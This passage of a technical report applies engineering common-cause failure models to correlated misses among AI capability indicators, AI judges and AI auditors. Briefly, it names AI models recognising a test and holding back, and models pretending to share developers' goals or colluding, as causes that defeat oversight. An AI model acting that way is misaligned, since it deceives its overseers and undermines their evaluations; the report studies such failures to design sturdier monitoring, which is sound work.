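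*Maximum likelihood and Bayesian inference for common-cause of failure model* (Nguyen and Gouno, 2019) offers further methods for handling the missing data. Any such correction still depends on components failing independently once a shock has arrived. Without that independence, we can infer little about the unobserved failures from the observed ones.

### Counting how many components fail together

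The alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models avoid unseen shocks by describing only the failures that people find. For a group of m components, let Qₖ be the probability that a particular set of k components fails in one event while the others keep working. Let C(m, k) be the number of such sets. The alpha factors are

αₖ = C(m, k)Qₖ / [C(m, 1)Q₁ + C(m, 2)Q₂ + … + C(m, m)Qₘ]

The alpha factor αₖ is the fraction of all failure events that disable exactly k components. The alpha factors of a group add up to 1.

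Suppose a plant always tests three pumps together and has found 100 failure events. One pump failed in 90 of these events, two failed in 8 and all three failed in 2. The alpha factors are then 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

The multiple Greek letter model describes the same data by counting individual pump failures. The events include 90 + 16 + 6 = 112 pump failures, of which 22 occurred together with another. The model's β, the probability that at least one other pump shares a failure, is 22 / 112, or about 0.20, although only 10% of the events involved more than one pump. The next parameter is the probability that a failure shared by two pumps also reaches a third. Engineers write it as γ, but this report uses g because γ already stands for the shock probability. Here g is 6 / 22, or about 0.27. Larger groups need one more parameter for each additional component.

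The beta-factor model sets g to 1. If each pump fails 1% of the time, the model gives a 0.20% chance that a shared cause disables all three. Using the actual value of g instead of 1 lowers that chance to 0.054% (own arithmetic).

These numbers depend on how the plant looked for failures. Suppose that staff had tested one pump at a time and checked the others only after finding a failure. They would have found a fault in all three pumps whichever pump they tested, but a fault in one pump only if they tested that pump, so triple failures would be overrepresented in the records. *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment of Common Cause* (O'Connor and Mosleh) uses a conversion that suits such data, and it gives a triple-failure probability of only 0.02% from the same 100 events (own arithmetic). Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*,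 works on separate estimates for pumps and other components that plants test in turn. Reviewers of AI indicators would also have to record whether they checked all the indicators at fixed times or went looking for other faults after finding one.

When counts are missing, engineers sometimes rely on judgement. Rausand and Lundteigen describe Per Hokstad's multiple beta-factor model, in which experts set a correction to β for each group size and each rule for how many components must work. For six components, the correction is 0.15 if one working component is enough and 1.9 if four must work. With these corrections and β = 0.10, shared causes would defeat the portfolio's any-one rule 0.3% of the time and its majority rule 3.8% of the time, compared with 2.0% for both under the plain beta factor (own arithmetic). The corrections come from judgements about industrial equipment, so the figures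 illustrate how much the choice of model matters but are not estimates for AI.

The table gives each parameter a meaning for AI indicators.

| Parameter | Meaning for indicators | What an analyst would have to count |
|---|---|---|
| β in the common-shock model | Share of an indicator's misses that come from a cause silencing the whole portfolio | Misses, sorted by whether their cause reached every indicator |
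| g | Probability that a fault behind two misses also causes a third | Episodes in which a shared fault silenced two or more of three indicators |
| αₖ | Share of episodes with any miss in which exactly k indicators missed | All episodes with at least one miss |
| Shock probability and c | How often a shared fault arises, and how likely it is to silence each indicator | Shared faults, including those that silenced nothing |

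Every row requires cases in which people later found out that the condition held. Without such cases, the parameters are clearly defined but can't be estimated directly. An analyst can instead set β from a checklist of shared parts or start from a prior distribution for the alpha factors.

### Components that share different things

Counting failures by size still treats the components as interchangeable, so every pair of pumps is equally likely to fail together. The portfolio violates this assumption because the four test-based indicators resemble each other more than they resemble the self-reported figures.

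O'Connor and Mosleh propose grouping components by what they share. In their invented example, pumps 1 and 2 share a location and a maintenance team, while pumps 1 and 3 share only an installation procedure. Environmental causes account for 50% of pump failures, and 5.7% of these spread to another exposed pump. Maintenance accounts for 35% of failures, and 3% of these spread. Installation accounts for 15%, and 0.7% of these spread. Summing over the causes each pair shares gives a two-pump alpha factor of 0.039 for pumps 1 and 2 and 0.001 for pumps 1 and 3. The first factor is 37 times the second (own arithmetic), although the pumps are all the same kind.

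The portfolio can be modelled in the same way with several shocks. One shock makes all six indicators miss, another only the tests, and a third only the self-reported figures. If misses again correlate as strongly as errors do, the correlation of 0.2 between groups requires the general shock to have probability 4.8%. The correlation of 0.6 within groups requires each group's own shock to have probability 8.7%, and each indicator misses 8% of the time when no shock reaches it. All six then miss with probability 5.5%, compared with 8.8% when a single shock was fitted to the mean correlation (own arithmetic).

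The average correlation therefore overstates the risk that the any-one rule fails here, because some of the dependence comes from faults that leave the other group working. This helps the majority rule less, because a shock to the tests alone prevents any majority. Between them, that shock and the general shock make the rule fail at least 13% of the time (own arithmetic).

### Where pumps and indicators differ

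AI indicators may have very different miss probabilities, whereas identical pumps fail at roughly the same rate. For unlike components, Rausand and Lundteigen suggest using the geometric mean of the failure rates, but warn that the result may be unrealistic unless the rates have the same order of magnitude. For indicators, the result can even be impossible. If one indicator misses 5% of the time and another 40%, the geometric mean is 14%, and a β of 0.44 gives a shock probability of 6.2% (own arithmetic). But a shock makes both indicators miss, so its probability cannot exceed the better indicator's 5%.

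Miss probabilities also change over time. The formulas for pumps assume a constant failure rate, and maintenance can help keep it stable. An indicator changes as developers train for a test, models approach the test's maximum score, or a company revises its counting rules. If developers start training for several tests at once, both p and β may change, so an old estimate could be wrong even for the same six indicators.

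Perhaps the greatest difference is that indicators have no repair cycle. Regular tests limit how long a pump's failure can stay hidden, and Atwood assumes that staff discover and repair every failure immediately. The timing of maintenance can also prevent common-cause failures. In an example from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, staff service three pumps a month apart and test each one a month after servicing it. The test will probably reveal a mistake on the first pump before staff repeat it on the third. But a developer may run a new model through every benchmark in the same week, so a flaw in the testing software can affect all the scores before anyone finds it. Nor can anyone make the condition "AI can carry out research projects alone" true in order to test which indicators respond.

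### Engineers' criticisms of ratio models

The beta-factor, alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models are all ratio models. They combine a component's total failure probability, which an analyst may know for a particular plant, with a ratio of joint to single failures from wider experience. The main argument for them is that joint failures are too rare for most plants to have enough data of their own. According to the Commission's guide, estimates of β also do not seem to vary much among widely different types of components.

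O'Connor and Mosleh object that this assumes a ratio estimated on one system applies to another. The ratio can change even when the probability of a shared shock does not. Suppose the shock probability in the portfolio is 2%, and better test design lowers an indicator's probability of missing by itself from 18% to 5%. Its total miss probability falls to 6.9%, so β rises from 0.10 to 0.29. Someone who kept the old β would calculate a shock probability of 0.7%, about a third of the true value (own arithmetic). A better portfolio can therefore have a higher β, and using a β from poor indicators may make good ones look safer together than they are.

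They also criticize ratio models for treating every cause of failure as able to spread, and for ignoring what investigators learn about a particular failure. A coding benchmark might miss because one of its files is corrupt, or because the developer deliberately withheld its best model from outside testers. With β = 0.10, the beta-factor model gives a probability of about 10% that all the other indicators missed too, in either case. Someone who knew the cause would give a much lower figure for the corrupt file and a much higher one for the withheld model. The beta-factor model also cannot credit a portfolio for a specific protection, such as an outside auditor who checks the self-reported figures. Some engineers are trying to include this information. In *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) examine a method that makes the causes of failures an explicit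 part of the estimates. Such methods need more detailed records, because they divide already scarce joint failures among several causes.

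## Setting a beta factor from a checklist of shared parts

Engineers often need a β for a system that has never run, or that has run for years without a joint failure. Rausand and Lundteigen name two ways to set β when there are no joint failures to count, expert judgement and a checklist. A checklist is a more disciplined form of expert judgement. The analyst scores one feature of the system at a time instead of guessing β in one step, and the scores together determine β.

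The method relies on the fact that a common-cause failure needs both a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic fault, such as a wrong calibration value in a maintenance manual. The coupling factor is whatever exposes several components to that fault, such as using one manual for every pump. Rausand and Lundteigen's examples of coupling factors include the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures and location. A root cause may stay unknown until something fails, but an inspector can see many coupling factors beforehand. This makes the method attractive for AI indicators, whose misses nobody has recorded.

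### Humphreys's table

Humphreys proposed a checklist in 1987 that is also part of the unified partial method. The analyst grades each of eight sub-factors from a (worst) to e (best), adds the scores for those grades and divides the sum by 50,000 to get β.

| Sub-factor | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 2,400 | 580 | 140 | 35 | 8 |
| Similarity | 1,750 | 425 | 100 | 25 | 6 |
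| Complexity | 1,750 | 425 | 100 | 25 | 6 |
| Analysis | 1,750 | 425 | 100 | 25 | 6 |
| Procedures | 3,000 | 720 | 175 | 40 | 10 |
| Training | 1,500 | 360 | 90 | 20 | 5 |
| Environmental control | 1,750 | 425 | 100 | 25 | 6 |
| Environmental tests | 1,200 | 290 | 70 | 15 | 4 |
| Sum (own arithmetic) | 15,100 | 3,650 | 875 | 210 | 51 |
| β (own arithmetic) | 0.302 | 0.073 | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

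Rausand and Lundteigen's slides put β at 0.001 if every sub-factor has grade b. This must be a slip, because the scores for grade b give 0.073 and only those for grade e give 0.001.

Suppose that an engineer grades two cooling pumps. The pumps and their grades are invented.

| Sub-factor | What the engineer finds | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Same room, with a wall between the pumps | b | 580 |
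| Similarity | Same model from the same manufacturer | a | 1,750 |
| Complexity | Fairly simple, familiar design | c | 100 |
| Analysis | A study of shared faults, with some gaps | c | 100 |
| Procedures | Written instructions, but one crew services both pumps on the same day | b | 720 |
| Training | Regular courses for the crew | c | 90 |
| Environmental control | Some protection from heat and dust | c | 100 |
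| Environmental tests | Thorough tests under realistic conditions | d | 15 |
| Sum | | | 3,455 |

β is therefore 3,455 / 50,000, or about 0.069. Half of it comes from the pumps' identical design. If a different make of pump raised the grade for similarity from a to c, β would fall to 0.036. In the two-channel system of the previous section, that change would lower the probability of failure from 0.21% to 0.14%. Raising the grade for tests from d to e would lower β by only 0.0002 (own arithmetic).

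The worst grades dominate the total because the scores are added and each step to a better grade cuts a score to about a quarter. A system with grade a for procedures and grade e for everything else has a β of 0.061, about 60 times the best possible value (own arithmetic). This seems reasonable, because putting two pumps in separate buildings does not help if the crew follows the same wrong instruction in both.

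Halving the divisor of 50,000 would double every β but would not change which of two systems looks safer. Someone might therefore trust the scores to rank systems without trusting the probabilities derived from them. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, every choice of grade depends on expert judgement.

### The checklist in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems. Part 6 contains a checklist of 37 questions about whether particular safeguards are in place. Twenty concern physical design, including nine on diversity and redundancy. Three concern analysis, ten concern people and procedures, and four concern the environment.

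Each question has two scores, X and Y, which count only if the answer is "yes". The analyst adds up the scores and uses the total to look up β in a table. β ranges from 0.5% to 5% for logic solvers, the devices that decide when a safety system should act, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. The standard has a separate β for dangerous failures that the system's own diagnostics detect. To find it, the analyst multiplies the X total by Z + 1, where Z comes from another table, before adding the Y total.

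Rausand and Lundteigen report several complaints about this checklist:

- Even designers find many of the questions ambiguous and hard to answer. One question is whether all components are "conservatively rated", for example by a factor of two or more.
- Diversity earns a lot of credit, although some industries avoid it because different kinds of equipment add complexity and invite maintenance errors.
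- The scores seem somewhat arbitrary, and the standard does not explain them.
- Improving the answers to one or a few questions leaves β unchanged, so the checklist gives designers little reason to make small improvements.

Partial credit would help with the last complaint. *Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, an appendix to an engineering handbook, lets analysts award any percentage of the maximum score. In one of its two score columns, programmable channels earn up to 85 points for being on separate circuit boards and up to 95 for being in separate rooms or buildings. A user still has to accept that separate boards provide most of the protection that separate buildings would.

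The engineering scales also cap β. Humphreys's table gives at most 0.30, and the IEC checklist gives at most 0.10, even for sensors. The example portfolio's mean error correlation converts to a β of 0.44, which neither checklist could produce if applied unchanged to AI indicators.

The checklist needs new questions for new kinds of component. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, adapt the approach to software in digital control systems and stress the need to identify attributes specific to software. Walls and separate rooms, which protect pumps from a shared fire, don't protect against a bug that every copy of a program contains.

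### An illustrative checklist for AI indicators

A checklist for AI indicators could start with seven things that indicators may share. The table shows one way each could cause a joint miss and which indicators in the example portfolio it could affect. Elicitation methods are the prompts, tools and time that testers use to draw out a model's abilities.

| Shared feature | How it could cause misses | Affected indicators |
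|---|---|---|
| Test items | Answer keys reject correct solutions | Four test-based |
| Elicitation methods | Testers give models too little time or poor tools | Four test-based |
| Models recognising that they are tested | A model notices the test and holds back | Four test-based |
| Graders | An AI judge marks successful work as failed | Two self-reported |
| Source data | Usage logs omit the teams that rely most on AI | Two self-reported |
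| Developer-controlled access | The developer withholds its best model and all figures about it | All six |
| Modelling choices | One analyst sets every alarm level too high | All six |

Each feature's score is the probability that, when the condition holds, a fault of this kind suppresses every affected indicator. A low score is 1% and a high score is 4%, a ratio similar to that between adjacent grades in Humphreys's table. These values are illustrative and uncalibrated. Every feature uses the same two values because no data justify ranking the features.

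Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, a preprint about AI systems that audit other AI systems, give a formula for combining such scores. If γ_c is the probability of a shared miss from part c, and the parts cause such misses independently, then

γ = 1 − Π(1 − γ_c)

Each factor (1 − γ_c) is the probability that one part causes no shared miss. The product of these factors is the probability that none of the parts does, so 1 minus the product is the probability that at least one does. Two features affect all six indicators. If both score high, each has γ_c = 0.04, and the probability of a shock to the whole portfolio is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%.

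In the next table, each indicator's total miss probability stays at 20%, so a higher score for shared faults means that fewer misses affect one indicator alone.

| Own arithmetic from uncalibrated scores | All scores low | All scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Shock to all six indicators | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| Shock to the four tests only | 3.0% | 11.5% |
| Shock to the two self-reported figures only | 2.0% | 7.8% |
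| β for the whole portfolio | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Any-one rule misses the condition | 2.1% | 8.7% |
| Majority rule misses the condition | 11% | 19% |

With these scores, the correlation between misses is 0.21 to 0.91 for two tests, 0.16 to 0.71 for the two self-reported figures, and 0.08 to 0.34 across the groups (own arithmetic). The portfolio's assumed correlations of 0.6 and 0.2 fall within these ranges, but this barely tests either set of assumptions because the ranges are so wide.

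The checklist is more useful for comparing remedies. Starting from the high scores, if outside testers gained access that the developer could not restrict, the access fault would be eliminated and the any-one rule's miss probability would drop from 8.7% to 4.9%. Eliminating the fault in the test items instead would lower it only to 8.4%, because the self-reported figures already offer some protection when the tests fail. Under the majority rule, each remedy would lower the miss probability from 19% to 16%, because a shock to the four tests is enough to prevent a majority (own arithmetic).

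Under the any-one rule, this ranking holds even if the scores are quite wrong. The test-item fault would need a score more than ten times that of the access fault before fixing the items became the better choice (own arithmetic). The list of affected indicators matters more here than the invented scores, and people can check that list by looking at how each indicator works.

The calculation leaves out the composite index's direct use of the coding and mathematics scores. It also assumes that a fault silences every indicator it can reach, which may overstate the risk. It covers only misses, so false alarms would need a second set of scores.

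### A beta factor inferred from language models

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the common-shock model to an AI agent and the AI systems that audit it. A fault escapes if the agent and all its auditors miss it. The agent and auditors may share a model family, training data, tools, safety filters or a host computer. As with the six indicators, adding auditors with the same shared parts then cannot lower the probability of an escape below γ.

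Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate β from a published result for a panel of nine language-model judges from seven model families, whose votes were worth about two independent ones. From this they infer a correlation of about 0.44 between the judges' misses. Assuming that each judge misses 10% of faults, they get a shock probability of about 0.046 and a β of about 0.46. They compare this with the IEC 61508 range of 0.005 to 0.05 for diverse programmable electronics, and conclude that β for the panel is about ten times as high as engineers would expect, even though the models come from several vendors.

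The size of the gap depends partly on the engineering range chosen for comparison. Theirs matches the one that Rausand and Lundteigen give for logic solvers. An AI indicator is more like a sensor, for which the standard allows a β of up to 0.10, and 0.46 is between four and five times that. Raising the assumed miss probability to the example portfolio's 20%, with the same correlation, would increase β only slightly, to 0.49, but would more than double the shock probability, to 9.9% (own arithmetic).

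Ghanem and Al-Bander describe the transfer from judging to auditing as "indicative, not established", because the judges scored generated text rather than auditing anything. The two researchers also did not re-examine how the original study arrived at two independent votes. They treat 0.046 as an upper limit on the shock probability, since the same correlation is compatible with any value from zero to 0.046.

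Two of their other caveats apply to checklists. Reviewers who share no parts may still miss the same faults, because some faults are hard for everyone to find, so a checklist with no shared features does not establish independence. The formula also overstates γ if two parts fail through the same mechanism. In the example portfolio, a developer that hides its best model might also give the analyst misleading advice about alarm levels. If these two faults always occurred together, the any-one rule's miss probability with high scores would be about 5.0%, not 8.7% (own arithmetic).

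Their most serious caveat is that nobody can currently estimate the separate probabilities γ_c. A panel's overall correlation might give one number for all shared causes together, but it cannot show how much came from the model family, the tools or the training data. The seven scores in the AI checklist have the same problem. Even a good estimate of how often all six indicators miss together would not show whether access or modelling choices caused the misses.

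### Do visible labels predict shared failure?

A checklist is useful only if observable features help predict which failures will coincide. Labels such as a developer's name or the type of method are easy to record but may be poor predictors.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether alignment techniques, which are methods for preventing AI systems from causing harm, fail under the same conditions. Developers hope that several imperfect techniques will be safe in combination, but this depends on how much their failure conditions overlap. Dung and Mai listed seven general conditions that might defeat a technique and judged which of seven techniques each condition threatens.

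Three of the techniques have very similar weaknesses despite their different names. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings, and a variant uses ratings from an AI system instead. Weak-to-strong generalization uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. In Dung and Mai's table, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. One is that a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals, and another is that checking an answer is not much easier than producing it. Dung and Mai attribute much of this overlap to the standard training process that all three use.

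Other combinations look better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. Only one condition in the table clearly threatens both, which is that a model generalizes from its training in dangerous ways.

If these judgements are right, a technique's training process is a better guide to shared failures than its name. But the analysis cannot test whether shared parts predict shared failures, because Dung and Mai partly inferred the failures from the parts. For example, they judged weak-to-strong generalization vulnerable to one condition because it uses the standard training process. They call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", and their table does not always match their text. In the table, they mark iterated amplification,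 in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they say it may be prone to both. For Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals, they leave the effect of extreme or sudden capability growth unclear in the table but call it a failure mode in the text.

Their approach does show that any list of shared parts can miss a cause of joint failure. Human ratings and representation engineering work in very different ways, yet a deceptive model might defeat both. Comparing the parts of the two techniques would not reveal this cause, because it lies in the model's behaviour. The AI checklist therefore includes whether models recognise that they are being tested, although this is not a part of any indicator.

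Tieman and Markou's September 2026 preprint, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, uses data on actual errors. They call a model's company and architecture weak proxies for independence, citing earlier evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. They tested whether the structure of models' ordinary writing predicts shared errors better than its meaning does.

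They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, about 190,000 texts in all. To compare two texts, x and y, they measured how well a compression program could shorten them separately and together. If C is the length after compression and xy is the two texts joined, then

distance = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they share no patterns that the program can reuse, they compress to 900 bytes together and the distance is 1. If the program can reuse patterns from one text in the other and compresses them to 700 bytes together, the distance is 0.6 (own arithmetic).

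Two texts can also look similar just because they use the same characters equally often. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of every response 20 times, calculated the distances again and removed the part of the original distance that could be predicted from the shuffled texts. The remainder reflects the order of the text. They call it inferred generative-process diversity because they treat it as a sign of differences between the processes that produced the texts.

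The models then answered questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For every pair of models, Tieman and Markou calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer, out of all comparisons in which at least one was wrong. They corrected this rate for chance, using the other 36 models to estimate how attractive each wrong answer was.

Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer errors. After controlling for the models' accuracy and for differences in the meaning of their responses, the average rank correlation between writing diversity and shared errors was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. The chance-corrected rate of shared errors was 0.167 for the pairs with the least diverse writing and 0.086 for those with the most, a drop of 48%. Between the pairs whose responses differed least and most in meaning, the rate barely changed,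 from 0.141 to 0.139.

The result is encouraging, but it depends on how the data are analyzed. Without the correction for shuffled text, greater distance went with slightly more shared errors, the opposite of the corrected result. The method of controlling for accuracy also matters. Before Tieman and Markou controlled for meaning, the correlation was −0.143 when they used the ranks of the accuracy measures but only −0.026 when they used the raw values in a linear model. They argue that the data support using ranks.

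The evidence itself is also partly redundant. The 703 pairs come from only 38 models, so Tieman and Markou resampled whole models, not pairs, to calculate an interval for each benchmark. Only four of the ten intervals exclude zero. The interval for the average is probably too narrow, because it treats the benchmarks as ten separate estimates although they all use the same models and distances.

The study does not directly show that labels fail, because its main analysis does not compare writing diversity with company or architecture as a predictor. It also examines models' wrong answers, whereas an indicator's miss may come from faulty measurement. It is most relevant to the row for graders in the AI checklist. If a developer replaced one of two identical AI judges with another company's model, an analyst might lower that score to zero. Tieman and Markou's method offers a further check on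 that change and needs only the judges' written output. But a correlation of −0.216 explains less than 5% of the variation in ranks that remains after the controls (own arithmetic), which is far too little to set a β. Even the most diverse pairs of models shared more errors than chance would predict.

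## Design effect and effective sample size

Interviewing ten people in each of 100 villages gives less information than interviewing 1,000 people picked at random from the whole country, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect, a term Leslie Kish introduced in his 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. The design effect is the variance of an estimate under the design used, divided by the variance under a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, n_eff.

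The same calculation works for indicators. The effective sample size, n_eff, describes the precision of an average and, under some conditions, the strength of the evidence, whereas the beta factor describes how often a whole group fails together.

### The variance of an average

Suppose that n indicators each have an error with variance σ², and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. There are n variances of σ² and, counting each pair in both orders, n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by n and therefore its variance by n²:

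variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The factor σ² / n is the variance under independence, so the factor in square brackets is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

In the village survey, n in the design effect is 10, the number of people interviewed in each village. If answers from the same village correlate at 0.05, the design effect is 1.45, and the 1,000 interviews give about as much information as 690 independent ones (own arithmetic).

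As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. The survey can get past this limit by visiting more villages, since people in different villages give independent answers. Indicators that all correlate with each other are like people in a single village, so adding more of them soon raises n_eff very little. Clemen and Winkler likewise found that the value of additional information can fall very rapidly when sources are dependent.

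The six indicators in the example portfolio have a mean error correlation of 0.387 before rounding. This gives a design effect of 2.93, so they count as 2.05 independent indicators. If more indicators were added and the mean correlation stayed at 0.387, the effective number could not exceed 2.59 (own arithmetic).

The mean correlation gives an exact result here even though the correlations differ between pairs, because the variance of an equally weighted average depends only on their sum. But adding indicators can change the mean. A fifth test-based indicator would lower n_eff from 2.05 to 2.02, and having ten tests alongside the two self-reported figures would lower it to 1.91 (own arithmetic). It falls because the added tests reduce the weight of the self-reported figures, which are the only indicators in the portfolio with mostly different errors.

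### Better weights, and Kish's other design effect

Giving the self-reported figures more weight prevents this dilution. Let R be the table of correlations between errors, with 1s on the diagonal, and let **1** be a column of ones. If all errors have the same variance, the weights that minimize the variance of the average are proportional to R⁻¹**1**, and

n_eff = **1**ᵀR⁻¹**1**

For the portfolio, this reduces to two equations. Each test has an unscaled weight a and each self-reported figure an unscaled weight b, where

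2.8a + 0.4b = 1

0.8a + 1.6b = 1

In the first equation, 2.8 is the sum of a test's correlation of 1 with itself and 0.6 with each of the three other tests, and 0.4 is the sum of its correlations of 0.2 with each of the two self-reported figures. The solution is a = 0.288 and b = 0.481, so n_eff, the sum of four a's and two b's, is 2.12. Scaled to add up to 100%, the weights are 13.6% for each test and 22.7% for each self-reported figure (own arithmetic).

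The gain over equal weights is small and depends on knowing the correlations. If the two self-reported figures turned out to have a correlation of 1 instead of 0.6, these weights would give an n_eff of 1.95, slightly worse than the 1.96 from equal weights. The choice of the next indicator matters more. Even with the best weights, adding unlimited similar tests would raise n_eff only to 2.27, whereas adding one indicator of a new kind, correlated at 0.2 with all the others, would raise it to 2.48 (own arithmetic).

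Kish also has a design effect for unequal weights, which is easy to confuse with the one for correlation. If independent observations have weights w, then

design effect for weighting = n × Σw² / (Σw)²

Surveys use weights mainly to correct for people's unequal chances of being in the sample. If 500 people have weight 1 and another 500 have weight 3, their 1,000 answers have the precision of 800 equally weighted ones (own calculation). When a survey has both clusters and unequal weights, Kish's combined formula multiplies the design effect from clustering by the one from weighting. Kish had proposed this formula intuitively, and *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) supplied a statistical model for it.

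The combined formula would give an n_eff of 1.92 for the portfolio's best weights (own arithmetic), which wrongly suggests that the weights reduce precision. The weighting formula counts unequal weights only as a loss of precision, because survey weights usually have nothing to do with which errors correlate. The portfolio's weights are unequal because they are chosen to cancel more of the correlated error.

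### Repeated readings of one indicator

Readings of the same indicator at different times are also partly redundant. If consecutive errors correlate at r, errors two readings apart at r², and so on, then for a long series

n_eff ≈ n(1 − r) / (1 + r)

Twelve monthly readings with r = 0.5 count as 4 independent ones under this rule, or 4.5 by an exact calculation. Reading the indicator weekly would give 52 readings but raise the exact figure only to 4.7, because errors a week apart would correlate at 0.85 (own arithmetic). More frequent readings may give an earlier warning, but they add little independent evidence.

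The rule assumes that errors fade over time and that the true value stays the same or follows a trend the analyst has removed. The error from a wrong answer key doesn't fade, so if it is the only source of error, a year of readings counts as one reading. Treating twelve months above the alarm level as twelve independent alarms, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by more than 500,000 (own arithmetic).

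### Discounting a likelihood ratio

n_eff comes from the variance of an average, so using it to discount a likelihood ratio needs a separate argument. Suppose that the readings are normally distributed and that the condition raises each indicator's mean by d standard deviations without changing the variances or correlations. When the condition holds, one indicator's log likelihood ratio is then d²/2 on average, and the average for all the indicators together is

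(d² / 2) × **1**ᵀR⁻¹**1**

Together, the indicators provide on average n_eff times as much evidence as one indicator, measured in log likelihood ratios. If all the correlations are equal, dividing the sum of the separate log likelihood ratios by the design effect gives the exact combined log likelihood ratio for any particular set of readings.

*Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a more general model for dependent sources and likewise finds the results reasonably tractable under normality.

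When every indicator has the same likelihood ratio L, the discounted ratio is L raised to the power n_eff. Six alarms in the portfolio then have a likelihood ratio of 3^2.05, or about 9.5, compared with 729 in the naive calculation. An observer with a 10% prior moves to about 51% instead of 99%. The best weights would give a ratio of 10.2 and a posterior of 53%. Six silences would lower the same 10% prior to 0.8% instead of 0.005% (own arithmetic).

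The result is sensitive to the error correlation, particularly at low values.

| Mean error correlation (own arithmetic) | n_eff of six indicators | Likelihood ratio of six alarms | Belief from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 729 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 81 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 27 | 75% |
| 0.387 | 2.05 | 9.5 | 51% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 37% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 29% |

Weights matter much more when the indicators disagree. Suppose all four tests are positive and both self-reported figures are negative. The naive likelihood ratio is 6.0, which moves a 10% prior to 40%. Dividing the total log likelihood ratio by the design effect reduces the likelihood ratio to 1.8 and the belief to 17%. With the best weights, the four similar positive results and the two negative self-reported figures almost cancel out, so the ratio is 1.02 and the belief stays at about 10% (own arithmetic).

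However, the portfolio's alarms are yes-or-no signals, and all these discounts are rough rules for such signals. Suppose that all six indicators repeat a single reading with probability 0.387 and are otherwise independent. Every pair of misses and every pair of false alarms then correlates at 0.387, as the rule assumes, but six alarms have a likelihood ratio of 4.5, which raises a 10% prior to 34%. If the indicators instead share an alarm probability that varies between occasions according to a beta distribution with the same mean and correlation, the ratio is 11 and the belief rises to 55% (own arithmetic). The rule's ratio of 9.5 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit. It can be much further off if misses and false alarms have different causes, as in the earlier example where six alarms provided almost no evidence.

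### Nine judges and about two votes

Language models that grade other models' work (AI judges) provide some of the best data on correlated errors, because researchers can give them questions with known answers. In the May 2026 preprint *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the label that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

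Kohli scored each judge on 1,000 pairs of sentences, recording an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0, and correlated the errors for all 36 pairs of judges. The mean correlation was 0.391, ranging from 0.161 to 0.603. This gives an n_eff of 2.18, with a 95% interval from 2.07 to 2.31. A second method, which does not assume equal correlations, gave 2.16. Adding more judges with the same mean correlation could raise n_eff to at most 2.56, and panels of five had an average n_eff of 1.96.

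A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns predicted about 94%. On the other tasks, the best judge was more accurate than the panel.

| Task | Mean error correlation | n_eff | Panel accuracy | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
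| SNLI (sentence pairs from another collection) | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better of two answers) | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The gap between 72% and 94% is better evidence of redundancy than the comparison with the best judge, because the simulation uses each judge's real error rates. A panel can lose to its best member because the others are less accurate, and nobody can identify the best member without known answers.

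Human disagreement, which can indicate that a sentence is ambiguous and its majority label doubtful, explains little of the correlation among the judges' errors. For the 179 items on which at least 80% of the annotators agreed, n_eff was still only 2.67. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the mean correlation fell to 0.060. Some sentences may still be hard for language models in a way that human disagreement does not reveal. Human annotators' errors also overlap, but less than the judges' do, with an estimated n_eff of 4.0 to 5.8 for groups of ten across the three language-inference tasks.

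Changing the wording, the order of the labels or the randomness of the answers left n_eff between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Whether two models came from the same company also made little difference. The two same-company pairs correlated at about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.389 across companies, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies.

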